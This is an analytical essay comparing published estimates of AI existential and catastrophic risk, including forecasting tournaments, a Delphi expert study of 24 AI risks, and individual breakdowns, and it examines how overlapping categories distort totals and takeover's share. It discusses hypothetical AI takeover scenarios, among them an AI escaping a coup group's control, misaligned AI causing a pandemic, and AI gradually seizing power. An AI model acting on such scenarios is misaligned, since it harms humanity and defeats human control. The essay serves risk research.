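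The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave it 0.12%. The study counted only extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million.

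The institute also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median rose to 32% and the sceptics' to 1%. The ratio between the medians fell from about 170 to 32, but the difference grew from about 20 percentage points to 31.

The forecasters' estimates came closer together when they considered a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. Someone who expects AI to develop slowly, or to harm people without killing most of them, can give a very low probability of extinction by 2100 and a much higher one for the wider question. Part of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about when the harm would come and how severe it would be.

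Even the concerned group's 20% may leave out many of the futures that worry people most. One commenter expected the economy to expand massively after an AI takeover and the AI systems to keep some humans alive. If more than a million people survived, this would count as neither extinction nor collapse under the study's definition. The institute had wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but after several interviews it couldn't find clear criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the loss of humanity's potential. Its advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

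A broader definition of catastrophe would probably also increase AI's share of the risk. Counting permanent rule by AI over a surviving population would raise the figure for AI, but it would add little to the figure for nuclear war and nothing to the one for asteroids. Ord uses the broadest definition of the forecasts here and gives AI 60% of the risk, whereas the superforecasters in the tournament gave it about 24% of the risk of catastrophe and 38% of the risk of extinction. Ord and the superforecasters also disagree about the dangers themselves, so a fair test of the definition's effect would ask the same people to divide the risk under each definition.

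## Expert ratings of many AI risks, one at a time

The forecasters in the previous section treated AI as a single cause of catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), 272 experts from 37 countries instead rated 24 separate AI risks, from discrimination to weapons, without giving a total. The list comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

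The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. Each expert rated only risks within their expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the results, illustrates this with a risk that is 20% likely to be negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. Its average severity is:

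0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

The percentages add up to 100% within each risk but not across the 24 risks, so an expert could give every risk a 20% chance of catastrophe.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

The researchers defined each level for ten kinds of harm. The table gives the top three levels for three of them.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
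|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

A harm can count as catastrophic without killing anyone. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, gives the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy as examples.

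The threshold for this level is far below an existential catastrophe. A million deaths is about one in every 8,000 people alive today, and $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. The covid-19 pandemic passed both thresholds many times over, and humanity recovered. The top level includes a few existential outcomes, such as extinction or a permanent worldwide dictatorship, along with a $100 billion loss.

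The probabilities are therefore not estimates of p(doom) or parts of it. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced probabilities of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

Press coverage has made the study's numbers sound deadlier than they are. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts see a one-in-five chance that within five years AI will acquire dangerous weapons-related abilities or do harm "that could kill millions". But that one-in-five chance also includes outcomes in which AI causes large financial losses and no deaths.

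Some experts counted losses that build up gradually. In comments on cyberattacks and scams, they spread the $100 billion over five years, treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, and argued that AI-assisted crime already costs more than that. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who each earn $100,000 were out of work for a year, the loss would be catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing.

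The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after people who tested the questionnaire thought it was too low, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion now fits no level, and one expert asked which to choose in that case.

### The probabilities

The experts rated each risk in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by September 2030.

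| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Saeri and colleagues report that mitigation would lower the figure for misalignment by 8 percentage points to 9%, so the figure under business as usual is about 17%. For false information, they report only that the figure with mitigation is at least 5%, and they don't list it among the risks that stay above 10%.

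Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm. The researchers caution that 10% is only a convenient reference level and small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across it. The order of the risks is also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9–26.4%) and competitive dynamics (12.0–21.6%) overlap considerably.

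Misalignment, the risk closest to AI takeover, is not on the study's list of the five most severe risks, although its probability of catastrophe is higher than that of false information, which is on the list. The researchers ranked the risks by average severity, and a risk can have a high average because moderately serious harm is very likely.

None of the categories corresponds exactly to a route such as takeover or misuse. Power centralization includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as the concentration of power, so the 18% is not the probability of an AI-enabled human takeover. One expert, for example, supported their rating by noting that the ten largest companies, most of them AI companies, make up 38% of the S&P 500. Misalignment is also broader than takeover, since AI systems that pursue the wrong goals could destroy important records or disrupt air travel without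 seeking power.

Mitigation lowers the estimates for the first five risks in the table by 7 to 10 percentage points. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may consider the largest risks easier to reduce, or that work on them may already be under way. But an expert who halved every estimate would also take more points off the larger ones, 10 from a risk of 20% and only 4 from a risk of 8%. The five estimates fall by about 39% to 58% of their original values, roughly what one would expect if many experts were simply halving their answers.

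One expert, commenting on overreliance on AI, wondered how much of the difference between the scenarios came from a habit of shifting answers by round numbers. The experts may also have imagined different policies, because the researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short.

### What the ratings add up to

The five risks that the researchers call most severe have probabilities of 21.5%, 21.0%, 18.0%, 16.6% and 12.8% under business as usual. If they all came from one person, that person's probability of at least one of these catastrophes would have to lie within these limits:

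- at least 21.5%, if every catastrophe on the list also counts as one from dangerous capabilities;
- at most 89.9%, if no catastrophe belongs to two categories and no two happen together.

If the five were independent, the probability would be about 63%:

1 − 0.785 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.834 × 0.872 ≈ 0.63

The full list gives even stranger results. Besides these five, another 13 risks have at least 10% each, and the remaining six have at least 5% each:

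89.9% + 13 × 10% + 6 × 5% = 249.9%

The probabilities can add up to more than 100% because one disaster can count under several categories and several disasters can happen in the same five years. However the risks are related, the sum is the average number of categories that someone with these beliefs should expect to reach the catastrophic level by 2030, which is at least 2.5 of the 24. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 93%. If that chance were only 21.5%, an average of nearly 12 categories would have to reach the catastrophic level whenever any did.

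Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high probability that at least one catastrophe will happen. They didn't ask the experts for that probability, and they think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated, which would make the probability of at least one lower than if they were independent.

The categories' definitions also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or an accident. The researchers say that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. In their supplement, they describe the list of risks as designed to be mutually exclusive, but in the main text they explain that the database's creators put each risk in the most relevant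 category without treating the categories as exclusive.

Read literally, "dangerous capabilities" might seem to contain nearly all of both the weapons category and the misalignment category. The numbers don't fit that reading. Weapons and misalignment have 21% and about 17%, a sum of 38%. If both were entirely inside a category with only 21.5%, at least 16.5 points would have to belong to both of them:

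21% + 17% − 21.5% = 16.5%

Nearly every misalignment catastrophe would then also involve people deliberately using AI as a weapon, which is hard to believe. The experts probably had a narrower idea of dangerous capabilities, or rated each risk without much thought about the others.

Several other categories describe conditions that make harm more likely, and the experts disagreed about how to rate these. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of being catastrophic because it directly causes other harms, including unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low probability because its bad consequences belong under the risks it leads to. Suppose a company racing its competitors releases an opaque, poorly regulated AI system that shuts down the power supply of several countries. Someone who reasoned like the first expert could count the event under competitive dynamics, governance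 failure, lack of transparency and lack of robustness, while someone who reasoned like the second might count it only once.

Different people also rated different risks. About 120 experts claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, 80 in power centralization and 34 in environmental harm. Even the lower limit of 21.5% therefore doesn't strictly apply to the whole panel. If specialists in dangerous capabilities are unusually worried about them, the full panel might have given that risk less than 21.5%, and might also have given a lower total.

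In one question, all the experts chose from the full list up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralization second, with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although people with relevant expertise had ranked it twentieth by severity. This may be because people outside a field worry about different things from those inside it, but concern isn't the same as expected severity, so the comparison can't show which ratings were biased.

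### One question about the whole

In Wave 9 of its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. These estimates are for a much smaller event than the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

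The experts and superforecasters also considered when the event would happen, supposing that it does. Both groups gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. For the experts, this implies a probability by 2031 of about 16%:

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16

The same calculation gives 17.5% for superforecasters. The institute explicitly states the condition only for the 2035 figure. If the 25% is instead the overall probability by 2031, it replaces both results.

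On the Delphi scale, 50 deaths is only "substantial" harm, two levels below catastrophic. A single AI-driven event that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would meet both definitions, but a train crash that killed 60 people because of a faulty AI system would meet only the Wave 9 definition. The Wave 9 figure of 16% is lower than the Delphi figures for dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralization, and about a quarter of the 63% for five independent risks. Even 25% would be surprisingly low, because the Wave 9 threshold is much easier to reach and the question covers every kind of AI-driven event at once. Both are reasons to expect a much higher probability than for any single Delphi risk.

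The Delphi experts may be more pessimistic than the Wave 9 panel, which also includes economists and other experts who don't work mainly on AI risk. The Delphi experts specialise in AI risk, some put themselves forward for the study, and they rated only the areas they knew best. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these factors may have raised the estimates, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. A lack of forecasting skill is a less convincing explanation, because the superforecasters in Wave 9 gave a slightly higher probability than the Wave 9 experts.

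The two groups also made different assumptions about how people will respond. The Delphi figure of 21.5% assumes no additional mitigation, while the institute attaches no such assumption to the 62%. A person who considers the two Delphi scenarios equally likely would put catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at about 17%, the average of 21.5% and 12%. That is almost the same as the Wave 9 figure, but it should still be lower, because it covers only part of the risk and has a far higher death threshold.

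The format of the Delphi questions could have raised the estimates as well. A detailed description of each risk may have made it seem more likely, as in the unpacking effect. An equal division among five levels of harm also gives 20% to catastrophe. Suppose each answer gave a weight of 0.25 to that equal division and 0.75 to what the expert believed. Even a risk that everyone considered incapable of causing a catastrophe would then get 5%:

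0.75 × 0% + 0.25 × 20% = 5%

This might help explain why none of the 24 risks fell below 5%, even with mitigation. It can't explain the highest figures, because in the same model an answer of 21.5% corresponds to a belief of 22%.

Differences in which harms people counted probably matter more. Wave 9 forecasters had to imagine an event, and most often thought of AI errors in critical infrastructure and of cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The Delphi experts could also count a worldwide loss of privacy, rising inequality or years of accumulated losses from fraud, none of which has to happen as a single event.

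The Delphi results are means, so a few people who counted accumulated losses could have raised them substantially. If a tenth of those who rated weapons and cyberattacks gave catastrophe a 90% chance because they thought AI-assisted crime already costs enough to qualify, they alone would contribute 9 of the 21 percentage points. The same people would hardly have changed the Wave 9 results, which are medians. In Wave 9 they would also have had to judge whether any single AI-driven event was likely to kill 50 people or cost $100 billion.

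## How the routes overlap and lead into one another

The 24 risks in the Delphi study overlap partly because their names describe different aspects of the same event, a problem shared by most lists of AI scenarios. Suppose a drunk driver rushing to meet a delivery deadline hits a tree and dies of a head injury. An official could correctly file the death under drink-driving, delivery deadlines, road collisions or head injuries, but adding up the deaths under each label would count this one four times.

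"Misuse" refers to people who intend the harm, "AI race" to a background pressure, "takeover" to an event, and "disempowerment" to the state people end up in, so one catastrophe can involve all four. For example, two companies racing each other might neglect security, which lets a criminal steal an AI system and set it loose. The system then seizes power, and people never get it back.

Categories can still overlap when catastrophes are sorted only by cause, because one cause can lead to another. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, uses the same four headings that Kauk later gave to language models: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. In one of its examples, as in the one above, three of these causes contribute to the harm, because a race weakens a company's security and someone with malicious intent is then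 able to get hold of its AI system.

Grey and Segerie also sort by cause, but they treat races and accidents as amplifiers that make every kind of risk more likely, not as separate categories. Converting shares from one list to the other would mean redistributing everything under "AI race" and "organisational risks".

Even with an explicit rule for mixed cases, a catastrophe can fit two scenarios. Clarke and colleagues excluded from misuse any catastrophe that misuse causes "in a war that would not have occurred without developments in AI". Suppose two countries fight over a border, as they would have done without AI, and AI-designed weapons turn the war into an existential catastrophe. This fits their war scenario, because AI made the war worse and the catastrophe would not have happened without AI. Under a literal reading of the exclusion, it also counts as misuse, because the war itself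 would have happened anyway.

### Three cases and four lists

The following cases are hypothetical:

- **Pandemic:** an AI system with goals that nobody intended causes a pandemic, and humanity dies out.
- **Coup:** a small group uses AI to seize power, but the AI later escapes its control and takes over.
- **Slow loss:** people hand more and more decisions to AI systems, which eventually seize what power people have left.

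The table applies the definitions in four published lists to each case and gives the main categories that fit.

| Case | Christiano's outcomes | Clarke and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Death through AI takeover, or death for other reasons if AI never takes power | Superintelligence or influence-seeking AI, or "other" if AI never takes power | Rogue AIs | Misalignment, dangerous capabilities |
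| Coup | AI takeover | Misuse, superintelligence, influence-seeking AI | Malicious use, rogue AIs | Power centralization, misalignment, dangerous capabilities |
| Slow loss | AI takeover | Easy-to-measure goals, influence-seeking AI | AI race, rogue AIs | Loss of human agency, competitive dynamics, misalignment |

Christiano's list counts both the coup and the slow loss as takeover because that category takes precedence over his others. The wording in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows that the category includes any AI takeover, however it began. This rule prevents double counting, but readers can't tell from his takeover estimate how much of the risk begins with people seizing power.

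The timing of the catastrophe is also unclear in the coup case. Most people lose their influence when the group seizes power and never regain it, so for them the AI's escape only changes who rules. But if the group's rule would otherwise have ended after a few decades, the escape makes the loss permanent.

A fixed series of questions can also assign each case to a single category. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* uses this method for catastrophes without a hostile AI takeover, starting with whether humans go extinct. If they do, the category is "war" when weapons kill them in an AI-driven war and "decay" for every other extinction on Martin's list. If humans survive under a permanent social order that limits their potential, the category is "totalitarianism" when that order is visibly dystopian and "non-anthropocentric disaster" when it looks acceptable.

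These categories hardly overlap, but some of the groupings are odd. Extinction caused by terrorists with an AI-designed pathogen counts as decay, and so does extinction after a slow weakening of society, although the two call for very different precautions. The questions also leave no obvious place for a collapse whose survivors can never rebuild and have no stable social order.

### Both needed, one after the other, or whichever comes first

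Two routes can both be necessary for a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that deploying AI-powered weapons without enough control over them could make a loss of control more deadly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people lose control of military AI systems, and a 30% chance, if they do, that the weapons are destructive enough to end civilization. If neither condition is enough without the other, the probability of catastrophe is:

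0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

A forecaster can correctly say that loss of control and the weapons each contribute to all of this 6%. Counting it once for each would give 12%, twice the actual risk. Preventing either one would remove the whole 6%.

In other cases one route leads to another, as when a group's AI escapes after a coup. Suppose that a group stages a successful coup in 10% of possible futures:

- in 4%, its AI later escapes and takes over for good;
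- in 3%, the group and its successors rule forever;
- in 3%, their rule collapses and humanity recovers.

In another 5% of futures, AI takes over without a coup. The total probability of an existential catastrophe is 4% + 3% + 5%, or 12%. A forecaster could divide this 12% in two ways.

| Rule | Human coup | AI takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| File by the first step | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| File by the last step | 3% | 9% | 12% |

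Both rows add up correctly, but AI takeover's share is 42% in one and 75% in the other. Two forecasters with identical beliefs could therefore seem to disagree about whether people or AI systems are the greater danger.

Routes can also compete, with whichever comes first preventing the other. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an engineered pandemic wipes out humanity in the 2030s and, if people survive that decade, a 50% chance that an AI takeover kills them all in the 2040s. The probability of extinction by takeover is then 40% (0.8 × 0.5) rather than 50%, because the pandemic may already have killed everyone. The total probability of extinction is 60%. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this kind of competition may explain why many respondents had lowered their estimates for superintelligence.

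Extinction is the only one of these outcomes that rules out every later route. People can still lose control of AI after a war from which humanity recovers. They may also have to prevent the same catastrophe more than once. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that people might prevent catastrophic misuse for some time but suffer it later, after the technology, the institutions or the people involved have changed.

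### What removing a route would achieve

If takeover has a 50% share of a 20% total, preventing takeover might seem certain to halve the risk. In fact, the result depends on how many catastrophes needed a takeover and how many others would happen instead:

new total = old total − catastrophes that needed the route + catastrophes that take their place

The table shows how much this can matter. Each row starts from the same 20% total and 50% share, and the other numbers are invented.

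| If AI takeover became impossible | New total |
|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 10% |
| Another catastrophe happens in 30% of the futures spared | 13% |
| Half of the catastrophes filed under other routes also needed a takeover | 5% |
| The measures that prevent takeover lead to a permanent dictatorship in 4% of futures | 14% |

The second row shows competing routes. In the pandemic example, preventing the pandemic removes a 20% risk but lowers the total risk only from 60% to 50%, because a takeover happens instead in half of the futures where the pandemic is prevented.

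The third row might describe terrorists who deliberately release an AI system that takes over. If a respondent counted those cases as misuse, preventing takeover would prevent them too, so the 50% share would understate the benefit of preventing takeover.

The fourth row reflects a warning from Martin that surveillance can outlast its purpose. People may need more surveillance to stop rogue actors from using dangerous AI, or adopt it temporarily to prevent a takeover. Governments could then extend it to other purposes or make it permanent, in which case a measure against one route would have led to another.

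Solving the alignment problem could have a similar effect. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage, a person or group controlling an aligned system could use it to dominate the world. Reliable obedience would make an AI takeover less likely, but it might make an AI-enabled human takeover easier. The paper describes the catastrophic risks from AI as independent, presumably because solving one does not solve the rest. But they are not statistically independent if preventing one makes another more likely.

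In the coup example, the shares are a particularly poor guide to how much prevention would achieve. Preventing every coup would leave the 5% of futures in which AI takes over without one, or slightly more if AI also takes over in some of the futures spared a coup. Preventing every AI takeover would leave the 3% in which the group rules forever, plus some of the 4% in which its AI would have escaped. If the group would rule forever in half of that 4%, the total would be 5%, and the two measures would be about equally valuable, whichever filing rule the forecaster had used.

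A background pressure can add to the risk of catastrophe even if no one names it as the cause. Suppose an AI race doubles the risk of takeover from 4% to 8% and the risk of misuse from 2% to 4%. In a survey about the final event, takeover would account for two thirds of the 12% total, misuse for one third and the race for none, even though ending the race would halve the total.

Hendrycks and colleagues think people trying to reduce existential risk have relied mainly on targeted work, such as technical research on controlling AI, and should also support broad measures that reduce several risks together. Saeri and colleagues similarly note that safeguards built into a general-purpose AI system could in principle reduce cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development at once.

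But a broad measure may have only a weak effect on each risk, so it isn't always better than a narrow one. In the race example, removing a tenth of the extra risk from the race would lower the total from 12% to 11.4%, while preventing a quarter of takeovers would lower it to 10%. The Delphi study can't show which kind of measure is more effective, because the experts didn't assess individual measures.

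### With and without an acute disaster

In the calculation described earlier, Sienicki and Sienicki add the probabilities of two kinds of existential outcome: those that involve a civilization-scale catastrophe, such as a war, and those that don't, such as a gradual loss of human influence. The two branches cannot overlap, but the same causes can contribute to both. For example, competition might weaken the safeguards against an acute disaster and also hurry people into depending on AI. Of the three cases described earlier, the pandemic belongs in the first branch, but the coup and the slow loss could go in either, depending on how much destruction the seizure of power involves.

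The branch a future falls in also doesn't show what caused its outcome. Suppose an AI-driven war kills a billion people, the survivors rebuild, and their descendants gradually and permanently lose all influence to AI for unrelated reasons. This future belongs in the branch with a catastrophe, even though preventing the war would not have prevented the loss of influence. As Sienicki and Sienicki say, showing that the catastrophe caused the final outcome requires a separate argument.

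*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between fast and slow causes, which is easily confused with distinguishing between acute and gradual outcomes. Decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an irreversible decline, such as a superintelligent system turning against humanity. Accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, including misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability, which together weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas does little harm but the total may do irreversible damage.

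Accumulative risk builds slowly but ends in a sudden collapse. If that collapse is large enough, it belongs with the acute catastrophes in Sienicki and Sienicki's division. A scenario in which people gradually lose their influence in a stable and prosperous world belongs in the other branch. A forecaster who gives 5% to "slow" catastrophes could mean either scenario or both.

An accumulative collapse also has joint causes, because it takes both a weakened society and a shock. Suppose AI makes society too fragile to recover from a major shock in 20% of futures, and a shock arrives in 90% of those. The risk of collapse is:

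0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

People who had to name a single cause of a collapse might choose the shock that triggered it, such as a war or a cyberattack, and give no share to the decline that had made society fragile. But preventing one kind of shock may only delay the collapse until another arrives. If society had a 20% chance of becoming this fragile, and then a 90% chance of suffering a shock that made it collapse, the overall risk of collapse would be 18%. Lowering the chance of a shock to 80% would reduce that risk only to 16%, while halving the chance of fragility would reduce it to 9%.

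Kasirzadeh gives no probability for the accumulative route and does not say where the critical threshold lies. Martin rates decay as highly plausible but less severe than war, because there is usually no obvious path from a weakened society to an existential catastrophe other than the spread of dangerous weapons. Martin based these ratings on initial intuition, and a scenario with a clear path may seem more dangerous partly because it is easier to imagine.

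Still, the missing path is a serious problem for anyone estimating slow risks. A society that declines over decades has time to notice and respond. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about disempowerment, arguing that widespread dependence on AI doesn't by itself show that people have permanently lost their influence, because they may still have realistic ways to regain it. An estimate for a slow catastrophe should therefore include both the chance that the decline begins and the chance that people fail to reverse it.

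### Where the slow routes fit

Published breakdowns differ in whether they have room for slow catastrophes of either kind.

| Breakdown | Where a slow catastrophe could count | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | A later AI takeover, or ruin "in some other way" | The total has a ten-year limit |
| Clarke and colleagues | Easy-to-measure goals, or "other" | "Other" has no published division |
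| Critch | Industrial dehumanization | It counts only if everyone dies |
| Carlsmith | Any takeover that meets all six premises | It must include a failure that costs over $1 trillion |
| Forecasting Research Institute's catastrophe questions | No separate place | More than a tenth of humanity must die within five years |
| Saeri and colleagues | Loss of human agency and several social and economic risks | The harm must happen by 2030 |

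Of these, only Critch assigns more than half of his total risk to a slow route, but his breakdown doesn't include a future in which people survive in comfort but have no influence. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition also excludes that future, so a forecaster who was certain of it could still answer 0% to the Institute's questions.

The "other" category in the survey by Clarke and colleagues probably includes some concern about slow routes. Martin, who had access to respondents' descriptions of their "other" scenarios, found that several described a gradual erosion of values, institutions and human abilities. Some described automation making critical infrastructure fragile. The published averages don't show how much of "other" these scenarios account for.

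The Delphi study gives slow routes their own categories, but Saeri and colleagues say that its levels of harm may be easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social and economic change, which could have distorted how the experts compared them. Extending the horizon to 2100 would give slow harms more time to build up, but it wouldn't remove this difficulty.

### Good enough for setting priorities?

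Researchers who use overlapping categories often defend them as practical tools. Grey and Segerie accept that most risks combine several factors and can't be separated cleanly. They use categories to explain the risks and to find points to intervene. Martin likewise presents rough scores as a way to choose which scenarios deserve more research, and doesn't suggest adding the scores up.

Overlap can even help in finding points of intervention. In the military AI example, listing the whole 6% under both loss of control and weapons is useful because dealing with either could prevent the catastrophe. Splitting it into 3% each would make dealing with either one look half as valuable as it is.

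The defence is weaker when people rank categories by size. Suppose a list gives misuse 8% and takeover 6%. Splitting misuse into pathogens and cyberattacks, at 4% each, would put takeover first even though no one's beliefs had changed. The Delphi ranking could be sensitive to such choices. Saeri and colleagues note that their category for weapons and cyberattacks covers both state weapons programmes and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools.

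Dividing a budget in proportion to the categories' sizes has the same weakness. It also gives extra money to catastrophes that appear under several headings, whether or not that money would help. A fair comparison would have to include each measure's cost and how much it lowers the total risk.

Forecasters could estimate part of this directly by giving the total risk twice, once as things stand and once assuming a particular route is impossible. If someone's total fell from 20% to 13% with AI takeover ruled out, preventing all takeovers would reduce the total risk by 7 percentage points by their estimate. They would have to consider what might happen instead, but wouldn't have to decide whether a coup in which the AI escapes counts as misuse or takeover.

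## The breakdowns compared on one scale

The published breakdowns differ in what they count, the period they cover, whose judgment they use and how they treat overlaps. The table lists them by the year people gave their answers.

| Source | Who judged | Event | Horizon | Form of breakdown | Exclusive parts? | "Other" category? | Do the parts give the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe from any cause | 100 years | By cause | Unclear | Yes, two | Roughly: 19% against 16.7% |
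| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 75 AI safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe due to AI, taken as given | None | Conditional shares | No | Yes, 25% on average | Means add up to at least 105% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | One researcher | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | Six steps | Not applicable | No | Yes, multiplied: 5% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk | A future much less valuable than it could have been | None | Two causes | No | No | No total |
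| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | By cause | Unclear | No | Superforecasters: 8% against 9% |
| Christiano, 2023 | One researcher | Irreversibly ruined future | 10 years after powerful AI | By outcome | Yes, in the 46% | Yes, 15% | Yes: 46% |
| Ngo, 2023 | One researcher | Takeover or existential misuse | None | By route | Yes | Yes, 33%, good and bad futures mixed | Yes: 31%, without the 33% |
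| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None, or 100 years | One route beside the total | The route lies inside the total | No | No: the route exceeds the total |
| Critch, 2024 | One researcher | Extinction | No fixed end | By route | Yes | No | Yes: 85% |
| Reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | One blogger | Extinction or disempowerment | "Near future" for one part | By route | Apparently | Yes, 8% | No stated total; the sum is 10.6% |
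| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 272 experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar harm | 2030 | 24 separate ratings | No | No | No total; the sum is about 250% or more |
| Wave 9 panel, 2026 | Experts | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | AI beside all causes | Unclear | No | Not applicable |
| Kauk, 2026 | 241 language models | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Most likely cause | No | No | Not applicable |

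### Takeover's share of the risk

These sources can be compared by the share of AI risk each attributes to AI takeover, provided that the source gives matching figures for takeover and for all AI routes.

Christiano's list allows the calculation twice, for ruined futures and for the deaths of most humans:

22% / 46% ≈ 48%

11% / 20% = 55%

The share can also be calculated from four other individuals' figures, while Clarke and colleagues asked for it directly. Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, put Carlsmith's scenario at 30% and all existential catastrophes from AI at 35–40%.

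| Source | Calculation | Takeover's share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviewer | 2.6 / 10.6 | 25% | The two parts may have different horizons |
| Critch | 35 / 85 | 41% | Only extinction counts |
| Christiano, ruined futures | 22 / 46 | 48% | Takeover has no deadline but the total does |
| Clarke and colleagues | Three scenarios together | About 50% | One of the three is gradual |
| Christiano, mass deaths | 11 / 20 | 55% | Some of the other deaths are only indirectly due to AI |
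| Lifland | 30 / 40 to 30 / 35 | 75–86% | Some takeovers may not fit Carlsmith's steps |
| Ngo | 24.1 / 30.8 | 78% | A third of all futures are unclassified |

Some of these shares depend heavily on how the scenarios are classified. If all of Ngo's unclassified futures turned out badly, takeover's share would fall from 78% to 38% (24.1 / 63.8). In Critch's breakdown, it would rise from 41% to 100% if industrial dehumanization, in which people gradually hand the Earth over to machines, counted as a slow takeover.

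The book reviewer's 25% share for takeover could be too high, because the 8% for other routes covers only the near future, while the 2.6% for takeover has no stated time limit. Extending the 8% to the same period could only increase it, which would reduce takeover's share.

The remaining sources don't provide a usable share:

- **Grace and colleagues:** dividing the mean for loss of control by the mean for all routes gives 120%, which is impossible for a share.
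- **Kauk:** the models named only the leading cause, so rogue AI's average share could be anywhere from 22% to 94%.
- **Carlsmith and Shlegeris:** both estimated takeover without a total for all AI routes.
- **Ord, the tournament and the Wave 9 panel:** they compared AI with other causes of catastrophe and did not divide the AI figure by route.
- **Saeri and colleagues:** the experts gave no total, and their 17% for misalignment includes harms far smaller than a takeover.
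- **Bensinger:** the two causes overlap, neither is the same as takeover, and there is no total.
- **Amodei, Bengio and the summit survey:** they gave only undivided totals.

A gap in one person's breakdown can't be filled with someone else's number. For example, Carlsmith's original 5% for takeover is half of the 10% that the median respondent to the survey by Clarke and colleagues gave for all AI catastrophes, but his later estimate of more than 10% would make takeover's share more than 100%. Neither result reflects Carlsmith's view of misuse or war, because the 10% isn't his.

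### Why agreement near one half is weak evidence

Christiano's two shares and the survey's 50% are close together, but the other individuals' shares range from 25% to 86%. That range makes it doubtful that experts attribute about half of AI risk to takeover.

The three figures near one half also measure different things. Christiano's 48% covers ruined futures, including those with many survivors, while his 55% covers the deaths of most humans. The survey covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by handling AI differently. One of its three takeover scenarios was a gradual loss of influence through the pursuit of easy-to-measure goals. Without that scenario, takeover's average share would be about a third instead of half.

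These three breakdowns are also not independent evidence. Two come from Christiano, and the 11% in one calculation is part of the 22% in the other. The survey had only 75 respondents, from the same research community as Christiano, and took two of its scenarios from one of his essays. Three of its six options were takeover scenarios, so someone who divided the probability equally among all six would also have given takeover 50%.

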